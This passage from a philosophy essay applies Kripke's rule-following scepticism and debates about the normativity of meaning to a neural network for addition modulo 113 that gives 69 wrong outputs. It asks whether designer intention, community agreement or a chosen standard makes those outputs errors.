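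The network with 69 wrong rows passes part of this test. Its answers match ours on 99.5% of pairs, but 0 + 68 is a very simple sum, and 5 is a bizarre answer to it. Kripke gives no threshold for "enough" agreement, so people might reasonably say either that the network adds with a defect or that it doesn't add at all. The test doesn't depend on where the weights came from, so it can also apply to the network made by chance. But correction can't change the answers of a network with fixed weights, whereas a child who says that 34 and 34 make 5 may answer differently after a teacher corrects her.

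Philosophers including Paul Boghossian have argued that the solution is incoherent. We might say that statements about meaning are all false but useful, or that their purpose isn't to state facts. Either way, some uses of these statements must be correct and others incorrect, and the sceptic can ask what determines which are which. The community's rule might be to say that a speaker "means addition" when her answers agree with theirs, or it might be a rule that matches this one until next year and then differs. George Wilson replies that the sceptical argument defeats only one account of facts about meaning, in which words get their standards from properties that speakers pick out in advance. Critics doubt that his alternative avoids the sceptic's challenge.

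### Designers and quus

If the standard comes from the designers, Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes it true that a designer intended addition modulo 113 and not g. His usual argument, that a speaker can't have considered every sum, doesn't apply here because the designer could write down the answer she wants for all 12,769 pairs in about 35 hours, at ten seconds a pair.

But the list doesn't remove the sceptic's problem about mistakes. If the designer writes 5 beside 34 and 34 in a moment of confusion, the list alone doesn't show that this was a slip, just as the answers of the calculator that never carries don't show whether anything went wrong.

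She will probably say that her standard is the rule "add and take the remainder", not the list. The sceptic can question "add" just as he questioned "count", and he can then question any further rule she offers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if she stops at a rule that supposedly can't be misread, she has to explain why it can't be.

Another reply is that meaning addition is a basic state of mind, which nothing else explains. Kripke admits that this may be irrefutable but calls it "desperate", partly because a finite mind would need a state that somehow covers infinitely many sums. This reason is much weaker for addition modulo 113, which has only 12,769 input pairs. But most designers understand addition modulo 113 through ordinary addition, which does cover infinitely many sums, so the difficulty may return.

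If the sceptic is right about people, there is no fact about which function the designer intended, so her intention can't make 5 an error. It would still be a fact that the network gives 5. Anyone who isn't convinced by the sceptic can use the designer's intention as a standard, as engineers do every day. That standard applies even to rows she has never looked at.

### Whether meaning is normative

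Kripke's sceptic also objects that dispositions can't determine meaning, because they concern what a speaker will say rather than what she should say. If she means addition by "plus" and wants to keep to that meaning, she should answer 125 to 68 + 57, even if she is tired and disposed to give another answer. A network's table has the same limitation, because it lists the outputs the network gives without specifying which outputs it should give.

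Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves this kind of "ought". Nearly all accept that a meaningful word applies correctly to some things and not to others. Daniel Whiting argues that this gives speakers permission to apply the word correctly and an obligation not to apply it incorrectly, although other considerations can override both. Critics such as Anandi Hattiangadi, Åsa Wikforss and Kathrin Glüer deny that meaning prescribes anything. Prime numbers may help to show how the critics could be right. The definition of a prime divides the whole numbers into two groups, but it doesn't follow that any number ought to be prime.

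If the critics are right, calling the output 5 incorrect may mean only that addition gives a different value. Any function divides the table's rows into those that match it and those that don't. Multiplication modulo 113 gives 26 for 34 and 34, so a perfect adder is incorrect on that row by that standard. Correctness in this sense gives no reason to prefer one function over another as the standard.

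If Whiting is right, speakers have obligations because of what they mean by their words, but it is hard to see how a network with fixed weights could have any. The obligations seem to belong to people. A company that sells the network as an adder ought to repair the 69 rows or warn its customers, because of what it told them.

### Error as a comparison

These difficulties support the view that error belongs to our assessment of a network and not to its computation. The network multiplies, adds and picks the highest score for 34 and 34, just as it does for 60 and 70. Its output is an error only relative to some standard, much as a malfunction is relative to a program. The check-number case is the clearest evidence for this, because 5 changes from wrong to right while the weights and every output stay the same.

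The 69 errors were there before anyone assessed the network, which is a good objection to the view that an output becomes an error only when someone judges it to be one. A misprint is a misprint even if no reader has noticed it, because the author wrote a different word. Similarly, once the designers have settled on addition, the 69 rows conflict with it whether or not anyone checks them. The view is more plausible if the claim is only that an error requires a standard and that the computation doesn't supply one.

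People can also apply two standards at once. Suppose a chip runs the network with the 69 unusual rows and outputs 68 for 34 and 34. The sum is correct, but an engineer would still send the chip for repair, because the weights and code give 5.
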